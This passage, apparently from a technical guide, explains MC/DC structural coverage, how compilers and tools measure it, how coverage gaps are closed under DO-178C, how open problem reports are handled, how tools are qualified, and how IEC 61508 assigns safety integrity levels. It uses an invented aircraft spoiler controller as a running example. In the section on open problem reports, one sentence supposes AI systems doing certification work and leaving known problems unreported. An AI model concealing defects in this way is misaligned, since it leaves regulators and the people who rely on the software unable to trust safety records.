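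The analyst checks which combinations the existing tests include rather than handing these five tests to the tester, because tests have to come from the requirements. T1 is TTTF and T3 is TTFF. T9 is TFTF, because the software treats the failed left sensor as "not loaded". T6 and T7, at 72.0 and 72.1 knots, are TFFF and TFFT, another valid pair for W. But T4, with the spoilers disarmed, is FTTT, which differs from T1 in both arming and wheel speed. To isolate the effect of arming, the tester can return to HLR-1 and derive T16: disarmed, both gears loaded, 40 knots, expected command "retract".

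### How many tests, and where MC/DC makes a difference

Testing every combination of conditions in a decision with n conditions takes 2ⁿ tests. MC/DC in its strict form needs at least n + 1, two for the first condition and at least one more for each further condition. For a decision with 36 conditions, MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests, while testing every combination would need about 69 billion, which would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second.

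In *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, Chilenski and Miller (1994) described the criterion as a practical substitute for testing every combination. In *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, Chilenski (2001) counted the logical expressions in the level A software of five airborne units to find out how often the difference matters. The units came from two airplane models in 1995, and their software was written in Ada.

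| Conditions in the expression | Number of expressions | Share | Minimum tests for strict MC/DC | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,491 | 81.4% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2,262 | 11.2% | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 685 | 3.4% | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 391 | 1.9% | 5 | 16 |
| 5 | 131 | 0.6% | 6 | 32 |
| 6–10 | 219 | 1.1% | 7–11 | 64–1,024 |
| 11–76 | 77 | 0.4% | 12–77 | 2,048 to about 8 × 10²² |

For 16,491 of the 20,256 expressions, MC/DC adds nothing to decision coverage because they contain only one condition. Most of the other 3,765 have two conditions, for which MC/DC needs three tests instead of the four required to try every combination. If testers exercised each expression separately, decision coverage would take at least 40,512 evaluations and MC/DC about 48,400, or a fifth more. A third of that increase comes from the 296 expressions with six or more conditions. These figures understate the difficulty,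 since a tester must find inputs to the whole program that produce each combination deep inside it. The sample is also small and old, consisting of five units from 1995.

About 32 per cent of the conditions in the same data were comparisons, such as a speed against a limit. MC/DC only requires each comparison to come out both true and false, so it can miss a wrong limit. Wheel speeds of 40 and 130 knots would meet this requirement for W even if the programmer had typed 100 instead of 72. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore recommend testing just below, at and just above the limit, as T5 to T7 do. Chilenski proposed adding such values to the definition of MC/DC, but did not study whether the benefit would justify the cost.

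### When other conditions may change too

Unique-cause MC/DC, the strict form, holds every other condition fixed and is the only form in DO-178B's definition. Masking MC/DC also lets other conditions change if they cannot affect the outcome. T1 and T4 (TTTF and FTTT) qualify because both gears are loaded in each test, which makes the part in brackets true whatever the wheels do. Only arming can explain the different commands, so the original tests achieve masking MC/DC without T16. DO-178C widened the definition to accept masking MC/DC.

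A reviewer can check for masking by hand. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, draw each decision as a circuit and work backwards from the output. An "and" passes on one input's value only if all its other inputs are true, and an "or" does so only if all its other inputs are false. If something blocks a condition's effect on the way to the output, the test does not count towards coverage of that condition.

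Masking makes it more likely that tests written from requirements will already achieve coverage. In the spoiler decision, five pairs of tests can show the effect of A under the unique-cause form, compared with 25 under masking. Chilenski recommended masking for this reason, after calculating that it would be nearly as likely as the unique-cause form to detect wrong logic.

Masking MC/DC can also take fewer tests than unique-cause MC/DC. Each condition needs a different pair of tests, one that makes the decision true and one that makes it false. With p true tests and q false ones, there are p × q pairs, so the tests can cover at most p × q conditions. For n conditions, the total p + q is smallest when p and q are about equal, which gives a minimum of 2√n, rounded up. For 76 conditions that is 18 tests, compared with 77 for unique-cause.

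Many decisions need more tests than this minimum. The spoiler rule needs five in either form, although the formula gives four. The decision (A or B) and (C or D) needs only four tests, TFTF, FTFT, FFTF and TFFF.

### The same logic written differently

Repeated conditions are the main reason for allowing masking. A programmer could write the spoiler rule as (A and L and R) or (A and W), which gives the same command for every input. Under DO-178B and DO-178C, each occurrence of A is a separate condition, but one can't change without the other, so unique-cause MC/DC is impossible. With masking, TTTF and FTTT show the effect of the first A, because the second bracket is false in both tests. TFTT and FTTT show the effect of the second A, because the first bracket is false in both. Adding TFTF and TTFF covers L, R and W, so five tests are still enough.

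Repeated conditions are rare in practice. Chilenski found strongly coupled conditions, where changing one always changes another, in 72 of the 20,256 expressions. Strongly coupled conditions include repeated conditions and pairs such as "X = 0" and "X ≠ 0".

Splitting a decision can make coverage easier to achieve and less informative. Suppose the programmer writes two statements, `on_ground := (L and R) or W` and `command := A and on_ground`. Four tests, TTTF, TTFF, FFTF and FFTT, achieve MC/DC for each statement separately. But the only test with fast wheels has the spoilers disarmed, so no test shows wheel speed raising them. A tester who looked only at the final command could not tell if W were missing. A stricter criterion, Observable MC/DC, requires each condition's effect to reach an output the tester can observe.

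### The dispute over what counts as a decision

Both of those statements are assignments, with no "if" or other point where the program chooses between two paths. Some developers argued that only such branch points contain decisions. On that reading, a programmer could compute the spoiler command in an assignment and follow it with `if command then`. The only decision to cover would then have a single condition, so two tests would be enough for a rule that otherwise needs five.

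The Certification Authorities Software Team addressed the question in *What is a “Decision” in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2002), usually called CAST-10. According to Rapita Systems, the paper discusses three readings of “decision”. The literal one counts every true-or-false expression, the relaxed one counts only branches, and an intermediate one applies the literal definition to MC/DC and the relaxed one to decision coverage. Zaeske, Albini and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* that CAST-10 rejected the branch-only reading because it makes MC/DC less thorough. CAST-10 also discouraged programmers from hiding logic in arithmetic or bitwise operations.

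CAST-10 is not official policy, although software specialists from the American, European and Canadian authorities coordinated it. An applicant who wants to use another reading has to agree it with the authority. The wider reading can add considerable work. In one case that Rapita Systems counted, it added nearly 2,400 decisions, or 11.4 per cent.

Zaeske and colleagues also quote CAST-10's assurance that MC/DC will address the logic however programmers distribute it across a system. The split spoiler rule shows that this assurance is too strong. Under the literal reading, testers must examine both assignments, but covering each one separately does not show that the whole rule works.

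### Source code, compiled code and short-circuit evaluation

Testers run compiled machine code, or object code, but analysts usually measure coverage on the source code. The two can differ considerably. Hayhurst and colleagues cite software-testing author Boris Beizer's estimate that tests running every source statement of well-written, logic-heavy code might run 75 per cent or less of the compiled statements.

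DO-178B and DO-178C accept source-code coverage at levels A to C. At level A, the developer must also show that any compiled code that does not correspond directly to source statements is correct. This extra verification applies only to that code, and Hayhurst and colleagues call it a common misconception that it requires MC/DC on the object code. An applicant may instead measure coverage on object code after showing that the result is equivalent to source coverage.

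Taking every branch both ways does not necessarily achieve MC/DC, even in languages with short-circuit evaluation, where equivalence seems easiest to show. In these languages, a program stops evaluating a decision once the outcome is determined. In C, the spoiler rule is `A && ((L && R) || W)`, and the compiler turns each condition into a branch instruction. If the spoilers are disarmed, the program skips the conditions for the gears and wheel speed.

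Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, showed that in general it does not. The spoiler rule is a counterexample. Tests FTTF, TFTF, TTTF and TTFT take all four branches both ways, but the right gear is unloaded only in TTFT, where the wheel speed raises the spoilers anyway, so a rule that ignored the right gear would give the same four commands.

*Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) cites a proof that covering every branch guarantees MC/DC if the diagram of a decision is a tree, with only one route to each condition. The diagram of the spoiler rule is not a tree because two routes lead to W, one through an unloaded left gear and one through an unloaded right gear. Tests can therefore make W both true and false without doing so on each route.

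Compiled code differs more from its source in object-oriented languages, because compilers add routines the programmer never wrote to create and destroy objects. Chilenski and Kurtz concluded that such programs need coverage measured on both source and compiled code, or on compiled code with links back to the source. They favored extending this to levels B and C, which went beyond what DO-178B required.

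### Links between components

Tests can achieve MC/DC in every routine and still leave the connections between routines untested, so they might not reveal the mix-up of metres per second and knots described earlier.

At levels A to C, a separate objective requires analysts to identify the data coupling and control coupling between components and confirm that requirements-based tests exercise them. Data coupling is one component's dependence on data that another supplies. For example, `spoiler_command` depends on the wheel speed that `check_inputs` passes to it. Control coupling is one component's influence on whether, when or in what order others run. If `scheduler` called `spoiler_command` before `filter_gear`, the command would always use gear data that was one cycle old.

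For logic, the required coverage measure becomes stricter at each software level from C to A. How thoroughly tests should cover coupling is less clear. In 2007, Chilenski and Kurtz listed as an open question whether coupling coverage should also vary with the level.

### How tools record coverage

Zaeske and colleagues divide the measurement into three steps: finding all the decisions and conditions in the source code, observing their values while the tests run, and comparing those values with what the criterion requires. People can do the first and last steps, but observing values inside a running program usually takes a tool. Established commercial tools such as VectorCAST and LDRA insert recording instructions into the source code before it is compiled.

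Some compilers now insert the instructions themselves. Kvalsvik wrote the MC/DC support in version 14 (2024) of GCC, a widely used free compiler. During compilation, GCC uses the control-flow graph, its internal map of a program's branches, to calculate which earlier conditions each branch result would mask. When the compiled program runs, it keeps two sets of bits, one for conditions found true and one for conditions found false. When a result masks earlier conditions, the program clears their bits. Coverage is complete when every condition has been both true and false without being masked.

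For TFTF, the program finds A true and L false, skips R, and finds W false. The part in brackets is false, so arming could not have changed the result, and the program clears the bit for A. The test earns credit for L false and W false. For TTFT, the program finds A and L true, R false and W true. Because W is true, neither gear could have changed the result, so the program clears the bits for L and R. The test earns no credit for the unloaded right gear, the gap that branch coverage did not reveal.

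Kvalsvik fixed the size of the bit sets at 32 or 64 conditions, depending on the target computer. Three of the expressions in Chilenski's sample have more than 32 conditions, and one has more than 64. Clang, the LLVM project's C and C++ compiler, gained MC/DC support in 2023 with a limit of six conditions, which 217 of Chilenski's expressions exceed. Clang's developers relaxed the limit in 2024. The commercial Green Hills compiler has had native support since 2019. GCC's method works for C, C++ and D, and for its experimental Rust compiler, but not for Go. Kvalsvik had not tried it on Ada, the language of Chilenski's sample.

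The main compiler for Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors, gained partial, experimental MC/DC support in 2024. Zalathar removed it in 2025 in *Remove all unstable support for MC/DC instrumentation*, having accepted the code with modest scrutiny and found it a major burden to maintain. The Rust Project's *Implement and Maintain MC/DC Coverage Support* sets a 2026 goal of rebuilding it on a better design, again as an experimental version, with stable support to follow if maintenance proves sustainable. AdaCore, which makes tools for safety-critical software, is prepared to supply engineers for development and long-term maintenance.

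The compiler matters more for Rust than for C because of macros, which generate code during compilation. Rust tracks which names belong to a macro and which to the surrounding program. An outside tool that wrote the generated code back into the source would lose that information and could change what the program does.

Rust programs also make decisions through pattern matching, which selects what to do based on the shape of the data. A pattern that matches only a sensor message containing a valid speed above 72 performs several checks without using "and". Zaeske and colleagues propose treating every pattern that can fail to match as a decision, and each part of it that can fail as a condition. According to the Rust Project, AdaCore intends to support ordinary logical expressions first and tell its customers to avoid pattern matching. That will severely restrict them, since Rust programs normally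 use patterns to handle errors and missing values.

### Generating the smallest set of tests

Listing every combination of conditions to find a minimal set of tests soon becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases* (Lee, 2025) presents a method called Robin's Rule that avoids listing them all. For an expression with n conditions, it sorts the expression by its structure and fills in a table of exactly n + 1 tests, in a number of steps that grows with n². Lee tried it on 25 expressions, fifteen derived from the specification of an airborne collision-avoidance system and ten generated at random. VectorCAST measured full unique-cause coverage for all of them.

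The method works only if no condition appears twice in a decision. Lee argues, citing Chilenski's data, that 99.7 per cent of avionics decisions meet this restriction, but most of those decisions have a single condition and need no algorithm. Of the 3,765 expressions with at least two conditions, Chilenski classed 72, or about 2 per cent, as strongly coupled. The method therefore still applies widely, though to a somewhat smaller share of the decisions that need it than 99.7 per cent.

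A minimal set can also lose coverage if a single test cannot be run. *EQ-Robin* (Lee and Nam, 2025) gives an example with five conditions and six tests in which only one pair proves the effect of the first condition. If the equipment cannot produce one of those two combinations, or cannot do so safely, the set no longer covers that condition. The paper's program rearranges the expression into equivalent forms, applies Robin's Rule to each, and stops at the first set in which every test is possible. If it finds none, it adds tests to the best set available.

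An engineer who uses these algorithms has to start from the requirement, not the code, as with any other test. If the expression comes from HLR-1, the five combinations are requirements-based and offer a reasoned alternative to testing all sixteen.

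## Explaining the gaps and getting the software approved

Software can be approved with coverage below 100 per cent, but only if the team explains every gap. For each piece of code the tests did not exercise, the team must find the cause and apply the matching remedy. NASA's software engineering handbook lists four causes: a missing test, a missing requirement, dead code and deactivated code. Defensive code, which programmers add to handle faults that should never occur, needs separate treatment because ordinary tests often cannot reach it. This invented table for the spoiler software has one gap of each kind.

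| Code the tests did not exercise | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| `check_inputs`: use the right wheel's speed if it is lower than the left's | Missing test | Derive T17 from HLR-1: armed, gears not loaded, left wheel at 130 knots, right wheel at 40, expected command "retract" |
| `check_inputs`: reuse the last wheel speed if a sensor message is late | Missing requirement | Write a derived requirement, LLR-5, send it to the safety assessors, and test it |
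| `spoiler_command`: extend at exactly 99.9 knots | Dead code | Delete it, rebuild the program and rerun the affected tests |
| `spoiler_command`: move a third pair of panels, found only on a longer airplane | Deactivated code | Keep it, and show that it cannot run on this airplane |
| `spoiler_command`: retract if the stored command is neither "extend" nor "retract" | Defensive code | Force the fault in a test, or justify the gap by analysis |

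The earlier tests gave both wheels the same speed, so the program never had to pick the lower one. T17 checks the protection against a single sensor stuck at a high reading. Coverage analysis exposed the missing test only because the programmer had written the comparison. If the programmer had used only the left wheel's speed, the tests would have run every line, and only a careful check of them against HLR-1 could have caught the omission.

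The late message needs a safety judgement as well as a test. Reusing an old wheel speed may be sensible, but it could also keep the spoilers raised briefly after a bounce. The safety assessors might accept this for one cycle but not for ten.

DO-178C treats deactivated code in two ways. If the code runs in another approved configuration, such as the longer airplane, the team defines that configuration and tests the code in it. If the code never runs on any aircraft in service, the team shows by analysis and testing that it cannot run by accident.

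Developers who follow good practice tend to add defensive code. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) recommends that developers identify foreseeable errors, such as division by zero or corrupted memory, and specify protection against them in the requirements. For levels A and B, it recommends considering run-time checks because analysis alone may not be adequate. Once a requirement specifies the response, a tester can use a debugger to put an impossible value into memory and see whether the spoilers retract. If the test equipment cannot do this, the team writes a justification that identifies the exact lines of code, explains why no test can reach them, and shows by analysis that they would respond correctly.

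A coding mistake can also cause a gap. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement for A and (B xor C), where "xor" means that exactly one of the two terms is true. The programmer types B instead of A, which produces B and (B xor C). Four tests that would achieve MC/DC on the correct code all pass on the wrong code. But whenever B is false, the first term makes the whole decision false and masks the "xor", so the analysis shows too few valid tests of it. To fill the gap, an engineer goes back to the requirement and adds a test with A and C true and B false. The program returns "false" when the requirement calls for "true". Engineers who measured MC/DC on the HETE-2 satellite's software also found errors through such gaps.

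### Why a test written from the code does not count

The quickest way to close a coverage gap is to read the code and write a test that runs the missed lines, but such a test can record an error as correct behavior. Suppose a tester finds the line `if speed = 99.9 then command := extend`, sets the wheel speed to 99.9 knots with the spoilers disarmed, sees "extend" and records that output as the expected result. Every line has run and every test passes. The approved program still contains a line that could raise the spoilers in flight, and if an engineer later deletes it, a test will fail.

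An official clarification of DO-178B, which Hayhurst and colleagues reprint, rules this out. Any test the team adds after coverage analysis must come from high-level, low-level or derived requirements. The clarification also says that code counts as "exercised" only if the tester has run it and compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to.

The rule keeps the coverage figure useful. A gap in coverage is informative because the testers did not write their tests to reach particular lines of code. If they had, 100 per cent coverage would show little about how well they had tested the requirements.

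An analyst still has to read the code to see what the tests missed. The analyst then has to find the requirement that the code implements and derive both the input and the expected result from it. Nothing in HLR-1 justifies choosing 99.9 knots, and in looking for a justification, the analyst discovers that no requirement calls for that line of code.

To spot a breach, an auditor can start with the tests added after the first coverage run and check which words of the requirement justify each input. Hayhurst and colleagues suggest that reviewers check whether the team has explained the reason for every test and whether there are problem reports for dead code. The auditor can also look in other records from the same period for new requirements and deleted code, since honest work on gaps usually produces some of both. If a project raised its coverage from 92 to 100 per cent by adding tests alone,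 either its requirements were unusually good or its testers derived the new tests from the code.

### Independence, configuration control and the four reviews

At levels A and B, DO-178C requires independence in checking structural coverage, so the programmer who wrote `spoiler_command` cannot be the person who accepts the explanations for its gaps. Hayhurst and colleagues advise reviewers to look in the team's checklists for who did each check, the date, the version examined, the findings, and any corrective action.

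Test and coverage results apply only to the version of the program that the team tested. Under configuration control, the team records the version of every requirement, source file, test and tool, along with every change to them. If someone edits `filter_gear` after the coverage run, the team can tell from the records that the coverage result is out of date.

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003) described four reviews, called stages of involvement, at which the authority or its representatives examine this evidence.

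| Review | Usual timing | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | When most plans and standards are complete | Whether following the plans would satisfy every objective for the software level |
| 2. Development | When at least half of the requirements, design and code is complete and reviewed | Whether the team is following its plans, and whether requirements trace down to code |
| 3. Verification | When at least half of the verification and test data is complete and reviewed | Test cases, results, both kinds of coverage, and evidence for the tools |
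| 4. Final | After the final build and all verification | The exact version for approval, remaining problem reports and the Software Accomplishment Summary |

Holding the middle reviews at the halfway point gives the team time to correct its methods. If the second review shows that the low-level requirements are pseudo-code copied from the program, the team can still write proper ones for the rest of the program. Reviewers check samples of the work, for example by tracing a few requirements to their test results or examining the coverage of selected modules. They record a failure to show compliance with an objective as a "finding" and a suggestion for improving the process as an "observation", which the team need not act on before approval.

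Hayhurst and colleagues divide the assessment of testing into six steps that fit these reviews. Reviewers first check the verification plans and decide which tools need qualification. They then examine the evidence for those tools, the test cases and procedures, and the team's checklists. In the last step, they judge how effective the testing was by looking at whether the tests passed, then at the explanation for each failure, and only then at coverage. Reviewers may occasionally accept a failed test if the explanation is sound, but teams usually fix the problem and rerun the test.

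Many of the failures that reviewers find begin long before testing. The tutorial's list of process problems includes planning for the wrong software level, underestimating the time and staff that MC/DC needs, having inexperienced engineers write the tests, and leaving critical functions until late in the schedule. Some teams measure MC/DC before the code is stable. Others measure statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC separately, although MC/DC includes the other two, and get conflicting results because they use different tools. Teams also rely on MC/DC to find complex or faulty logic that they should have addressed earlier.

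The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) replaced the earlier order and no longer prescribes four reviews. The scope and number of reviews, "if any", now depend on factors such as the software level, the novelty of the design and the applicant's experience. The agency can also delegate reviews to designees, whom it authorises to act on its behalf. If the FAA chooses not to take part, an applicant meets the objectives for liaison with the authority by producing the required documents. An experienced company may therefore receive little direct scrutiny, which makes the independence of its own checks more important.

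Before an official ground or flight test, inspectors still have to confirm that the equipment contains the right program. According to the FAA, they check that the files came from the controlled library, that engineers followed the approved build and loading instructions, and that the part and version numbers in the unit are correct.

### Approval with known problems

The final review ends with the Software Accomplishment Summary, in which the applicant describes the finished software, states that it complies with DO-178C, and lists the remaining problems. The summary becomes part of the approved design, along with the requirements, the executable program and an index of exact versions. Above level D, the approved design also includes the design description and source code.

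The FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (AC 20-189, 2022) defines an open problem report as one the team has not closed by the time of approval. A report starts as "recorded" and becomes "classified" when the team assigns it a category. It is "resolved" once the team has corrected or fully mitigated the problem and verified the result, and "closed" only after a formal review confirms this. A fault that engineers have fixed and retested therefore remains open until that review takes place. EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* uses the same four states.

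The circular requires at least four classes, and a problem that fits several goes into the most serious:

- *Significant* problems could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, or affect compliance with operating rules. An example is a two-second delay in raising the spoilers after a power interruption, if the longer landing run significantly reduces safety margins.
- *Functional* problems affect what the equipment does without reaching that severity, such as an "armed" message that appears late on a maintenance screen.
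- *Process* problems are departures from the team's procedures that cannot affect safety or function. A reviewer may have used an outdated checklist.
- *Life cycle data* problems are faults in the documents, such as a wrong requirement number in the design description.

The applicant must resolve a significant problem before approval unless a mitigation or justification makes its effect on safety acceptable. For the two-second delay, the applicant might propose that crews allow for a longer landing distance after a power interruption. The summary of open problems would then have to describe that restriction and the conditions under which the delay occurs. The summary must also justify any claim that process and document problems cannot affect safety or function.

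A supplier working alone often cannot judge a problem's severity, because it does not control the rest of the airplane. If a problem might be functional in one installation and significant in another, the supplier must classify it as significant. The applicant must also look for relationships between open problems, since two faults that are harmless separately may be harmful together.

Software that is finished in this sense may contain known defects, provided the applicant has disclosed them, assessed their effects, and shown that the remaining ones are acceptable. Other defects may also exist. The process relies on whoever does the work to record the problems they find, so it would be weaker if AI systems did the work and left problems unreported.

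### When a tool needs its own evidence

Tools produce much of the evidence for approval, and they contain errors. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Compilers can insert errors, but teams do not usually qualify them because running tests on the compiled program checks the compiler's output. A coverage tool normally needs qualification because nobody repeats its analysis by hand.

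DO-330 sets out the evidence required for each of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains the three criteria in DO-178C for choosing between them.

| Criterion | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The output becomes part of the airborne software | A code generator whose output nobody checks | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
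| 2. The tool verifies one thing, and the team uses the result to reduce other work as well | An analyser that proves no calculation can overflow, if the team then omits some robustness tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool might miss an error, and the team claims only what it checks | A program that checks code against a coding standard | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same analyser can fall under criterion 2 or 3, depending on what the team claims. DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors, and Pothon explains that the larger claim, which falls under criterion 2, removes one of them. At TQL-4, the tool's developer must describe all its functions and verify that it complies with the description. Without that evidence, the team can still use the tool at TQL-5 but has to give up the larger claim.

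Tool qualification applies to a particular use. The user states what the tool must do for the project, installs it in the project's own environment and tests it there. One concern with a coverage tool is that the recording instructions it adds can change how the program behaves. Hayhurst and colleagues describe an expression that calls two functions, where the second depends on a change made by the first. The added instructions may lead the compiler to reverse the order of the calls, and the program then misbehaves only while the team is measuring coverage. Teams usually check for this by running the same tests with and without the added instructions and comparing the results.

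For the FAA report *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007) examined how well coverage tools perform. They found 31 such tools on the market and wrote a prototype suite of 165 small tests in Ada. They tried the suite on three tools, two commercial ones used in aviation and one Boeing had developed for itself. They lacked the resources to run every test on every tool.

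| Result | Tool X | Tool Y | Tool Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 158 | 146 | 156 |
| Correct coverage report | 120 | 75 | 122 |
| Reported coverage that the test had not achieved | 13 | 15 | 24 |
| Failed to report coverage that the test had achieved | 11 | 26 | 3 |
| Other | 14 | 30 | 7 |

The third row is the most worrying for safety, because a false report of coverage hides a gap that the team should have explained. The opposite error mainly wastes time. Six of the 52 false reports of coverage came from documented limitations of the tools. The "other" results include 18 crashes of Tool Y and tests with no single right answer, because acceptable forms of MC/DC give different results on them.

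Santhanam and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and tools have changed since 2007, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. Even so, they found the number of errors somewhat surprising for an incomplete test suite. They attributed most of the uncertainty about qualifying coverage tools to ambiguity in the coverage definitions themselves. Qualification cannot remove that ambiguity, because a team that misunderstands MC/DC can write its misunderstanding into the tool's requirements, and a tool that meets those requirements will pass qualification.

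### How a later change reopens the work

Approval covers one version of the software. When developers modify it, the FAA expects a change impact analysis, which determines what the change affects and what they must verify again. The developers summarise the results in the certification plan or the Software Accomplishment Summary.

According to the FAA's best practices, the analysis identifies the released version that the developers are changing, the problem reports they intend to resolve, and any new functions. It then covers changes to the software level, tools, processor, configuration data and interfaces, as well as to the requirements, design and code. It must also include unedited parts that the change affects.

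Raising the gear filter from six readings to ten, as in the earlier example, changes only one number in the source code. LLR-4 still has to go back to the safety assessors, and the analysis should reveal the conflict with HLR-2 that the trace table does not show. The team then runs regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change has broken anything. If T12 fails, the team needs a steadier sensor or a longer time limit, and a new limit has to go back to the system engineers.

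A new compiler version could alter instructions throughout the compiled program even if the source code hasn't changed, so the team may have to rerun every test. Problems found after approval also go through the problem-reporting process. If a problem points to a wider weakness in how the team works, the team must correct that too.

Even unmodified software needs another assessment before it goes into a different airplane. The developer reviews its service history, any airworthiness directives (mandatory safety orders) and open problem reports that could affect safety in the new installation. The new airplane may also require a higher software level. For example, if it has larger spoiler panels and their deployment in flight would be catastrophic, the developer must bring software approved at level B up to level A, which makes re-approval more expensive.

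## Completion under IEC 61508 and the standards derived from it

A manufacturer can have an industrial safety controller assessed once and then sell it for use in refineries, cranes and other machinery, whereas a spoiler controller needs another assessment for each new type of airplane. The consultancy Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) calls such industrial components "compliant items" and notes that private assessors such as Germany's TÜV organisations often examine them. The builder of the complete system must still show that the component suits it.

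IEC 61508 also covers more of the safety lifecycle than DO-178C, from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning. The third of its seven parts deals with software.

### From a tolerable risk to a SIL

Suppose a refinery vessel overheats about once every ten years, and a shutdown system must then close the fuel valve. If the owner can tolerate an explosion no more than once in 50,000 years, the system may fail on at most one demand in 5,000, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. This puts the shutdown function in SIL 3. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, list the bands:

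| SIL | Probability of failure on demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a late draft of the first edition's software part, prohibits claiming a failure measure lower than the bottom of the SIL 4 bands for a single system.

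### Why hardware gets a number and software gets a list

Hardware engineers can calculate whether the shutdown system meets its target. They might estimate the probability of failure on demand at 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the temperature sensor, 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the computer and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the valve. The total, 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, is within the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

That sum includes nothing for software, because IEC 61508 classes software faults as systematic rather than random. The standard prescribes development techniques instead of a calculation. The 1997 draft assigned a SIL to the software itself. The current second edition (IEC, 2010) grades techniques by "systematic capability" (SC), a scale from 1 to 4 that expresses confidence in how well the developers have avoided systematic faults. A component with SC 3 can serve a SIL 3 function, but one with SC 2 cannot do so alone.

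Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, found it odd that the standard does not require anyone to demonstrate the software's reliability, even though the software must help meet the safety function's reliability target. In the refinery example, the hardware leaves 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the software, or about one failure in 33,000 demands. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 100,000 realistic simulated demands without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated such a figure to an assessor.

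### The technique tables and what a departure takes

Annex A of the software part lists techniques for each phase, and Annex B gives more detail on some of them. Each technique has a grade at each SIL: highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), no recommendation, or positively not recommended (NR). In the 1997 draft, for instance, fault correction by artificial intelligence was graded NR at SIL 2 and above.

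Parasoft's *Guide to Achieving Functional Safety in Industrial Automation*, from a maker of testing tools, reproduces the 2010 edition's grades for structural coverage:

| 100 per cent coverage of | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry points | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Statements | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Branches | R | R | HR | HR |
| Conditions (MC/DC) | R | R | R | HR |

Entry-point coverage only requires the tests to call every subroutine at least once. Branch coverage requires them to take every branch both ways.

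Under the 1997 draft, a developer who omits an HR technique or uses an NR one must explain why during safety planning and agree the explanation with the assessor. For example, a team that did not want to measure branch coverage for the refinery's SIL 3 software might propose to prove the valve logic mathematically. Its explanation would identify the branches the proof covers and describe how the team will test the rest. The team should not wait to see how low its coverage is before writing this explanation. It can omit a technique graded R, such as MC/DC at SIL 3, without explaining why.

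Parasoft numbers the rows 7a to 7d. In the 1997 draft, letters mark alternatives, and a developer has to satisfy only one of them. Taken literally, that rule would let a SIL 4 team stop once its tests had called every subroutine. The rising grades would then serve no purpose, so a team should agree early with its assessor on which rows it must satisfy.

A more important difference from aviation is where the tests come from. The 1997 draft lets testers derive tests of a subsystem from the specification and the code together. Only black-box tests of the complete software must come from the specification alone. A tester could therefore write a test to reach a line that no other test had run, which DO-178C forbids. Unless a SIL 3 team chooses to test from requirements alone, its 100 per cent statement coverage is weaker evidence than the same figure at level C.

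### The safety lifecycle and the assessor

The software lifecycle starts with safety requirements, such as "close the fuel valve within two seconds when the temperature exceeds 400 °C". The team plans how it will validate the software, designs the architecture and then the modules, and writes the code. It tests the modules, then the integrated software, then the software on its hardware. After each phase, someone verifies that the phase's outputs agree with its inputs.

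In validation, the last step, testers simulate normal signals, anticipated events and the dangerous conditions that should cause a shutdown. Their report must state either that the software passed or why it failed. Under the 1997 draft, the tests should also show that the software performs no unintended functions. Tests alone cannot show this, and the 2010 tables highly recommend traceability, which might expose such functions, only at SIL 3 and 4. DO-178C requires some traceability even at level D.

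A functional safety assessor then judges the evidence. Under Part 1 of the 2010 edition, the assessor must be at least an independent person at SIL 1, an independent person or department at SIL 2, an independent department or organisation at SIL 3, and an independent organisation at SIL 4. The choice at SIL 2 and SIL 3 depends on factors such as how novel and complex the design is. Using a complete set of HR techniques is not sufficient by itself. According to the 1997 draft, choosing techniques from the tables does not guarantee the required integrity, and the assessor should consider whether the methods suit the problem and whether the developers fully understand them.

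A favourable assessment does not bind a regulator either. In its British guide to assessing software against the standard, the 61508 Association (2023) states that inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, need not accept such an assessment as sufficient evidence that software is safe.

### Software that is "proven in use"

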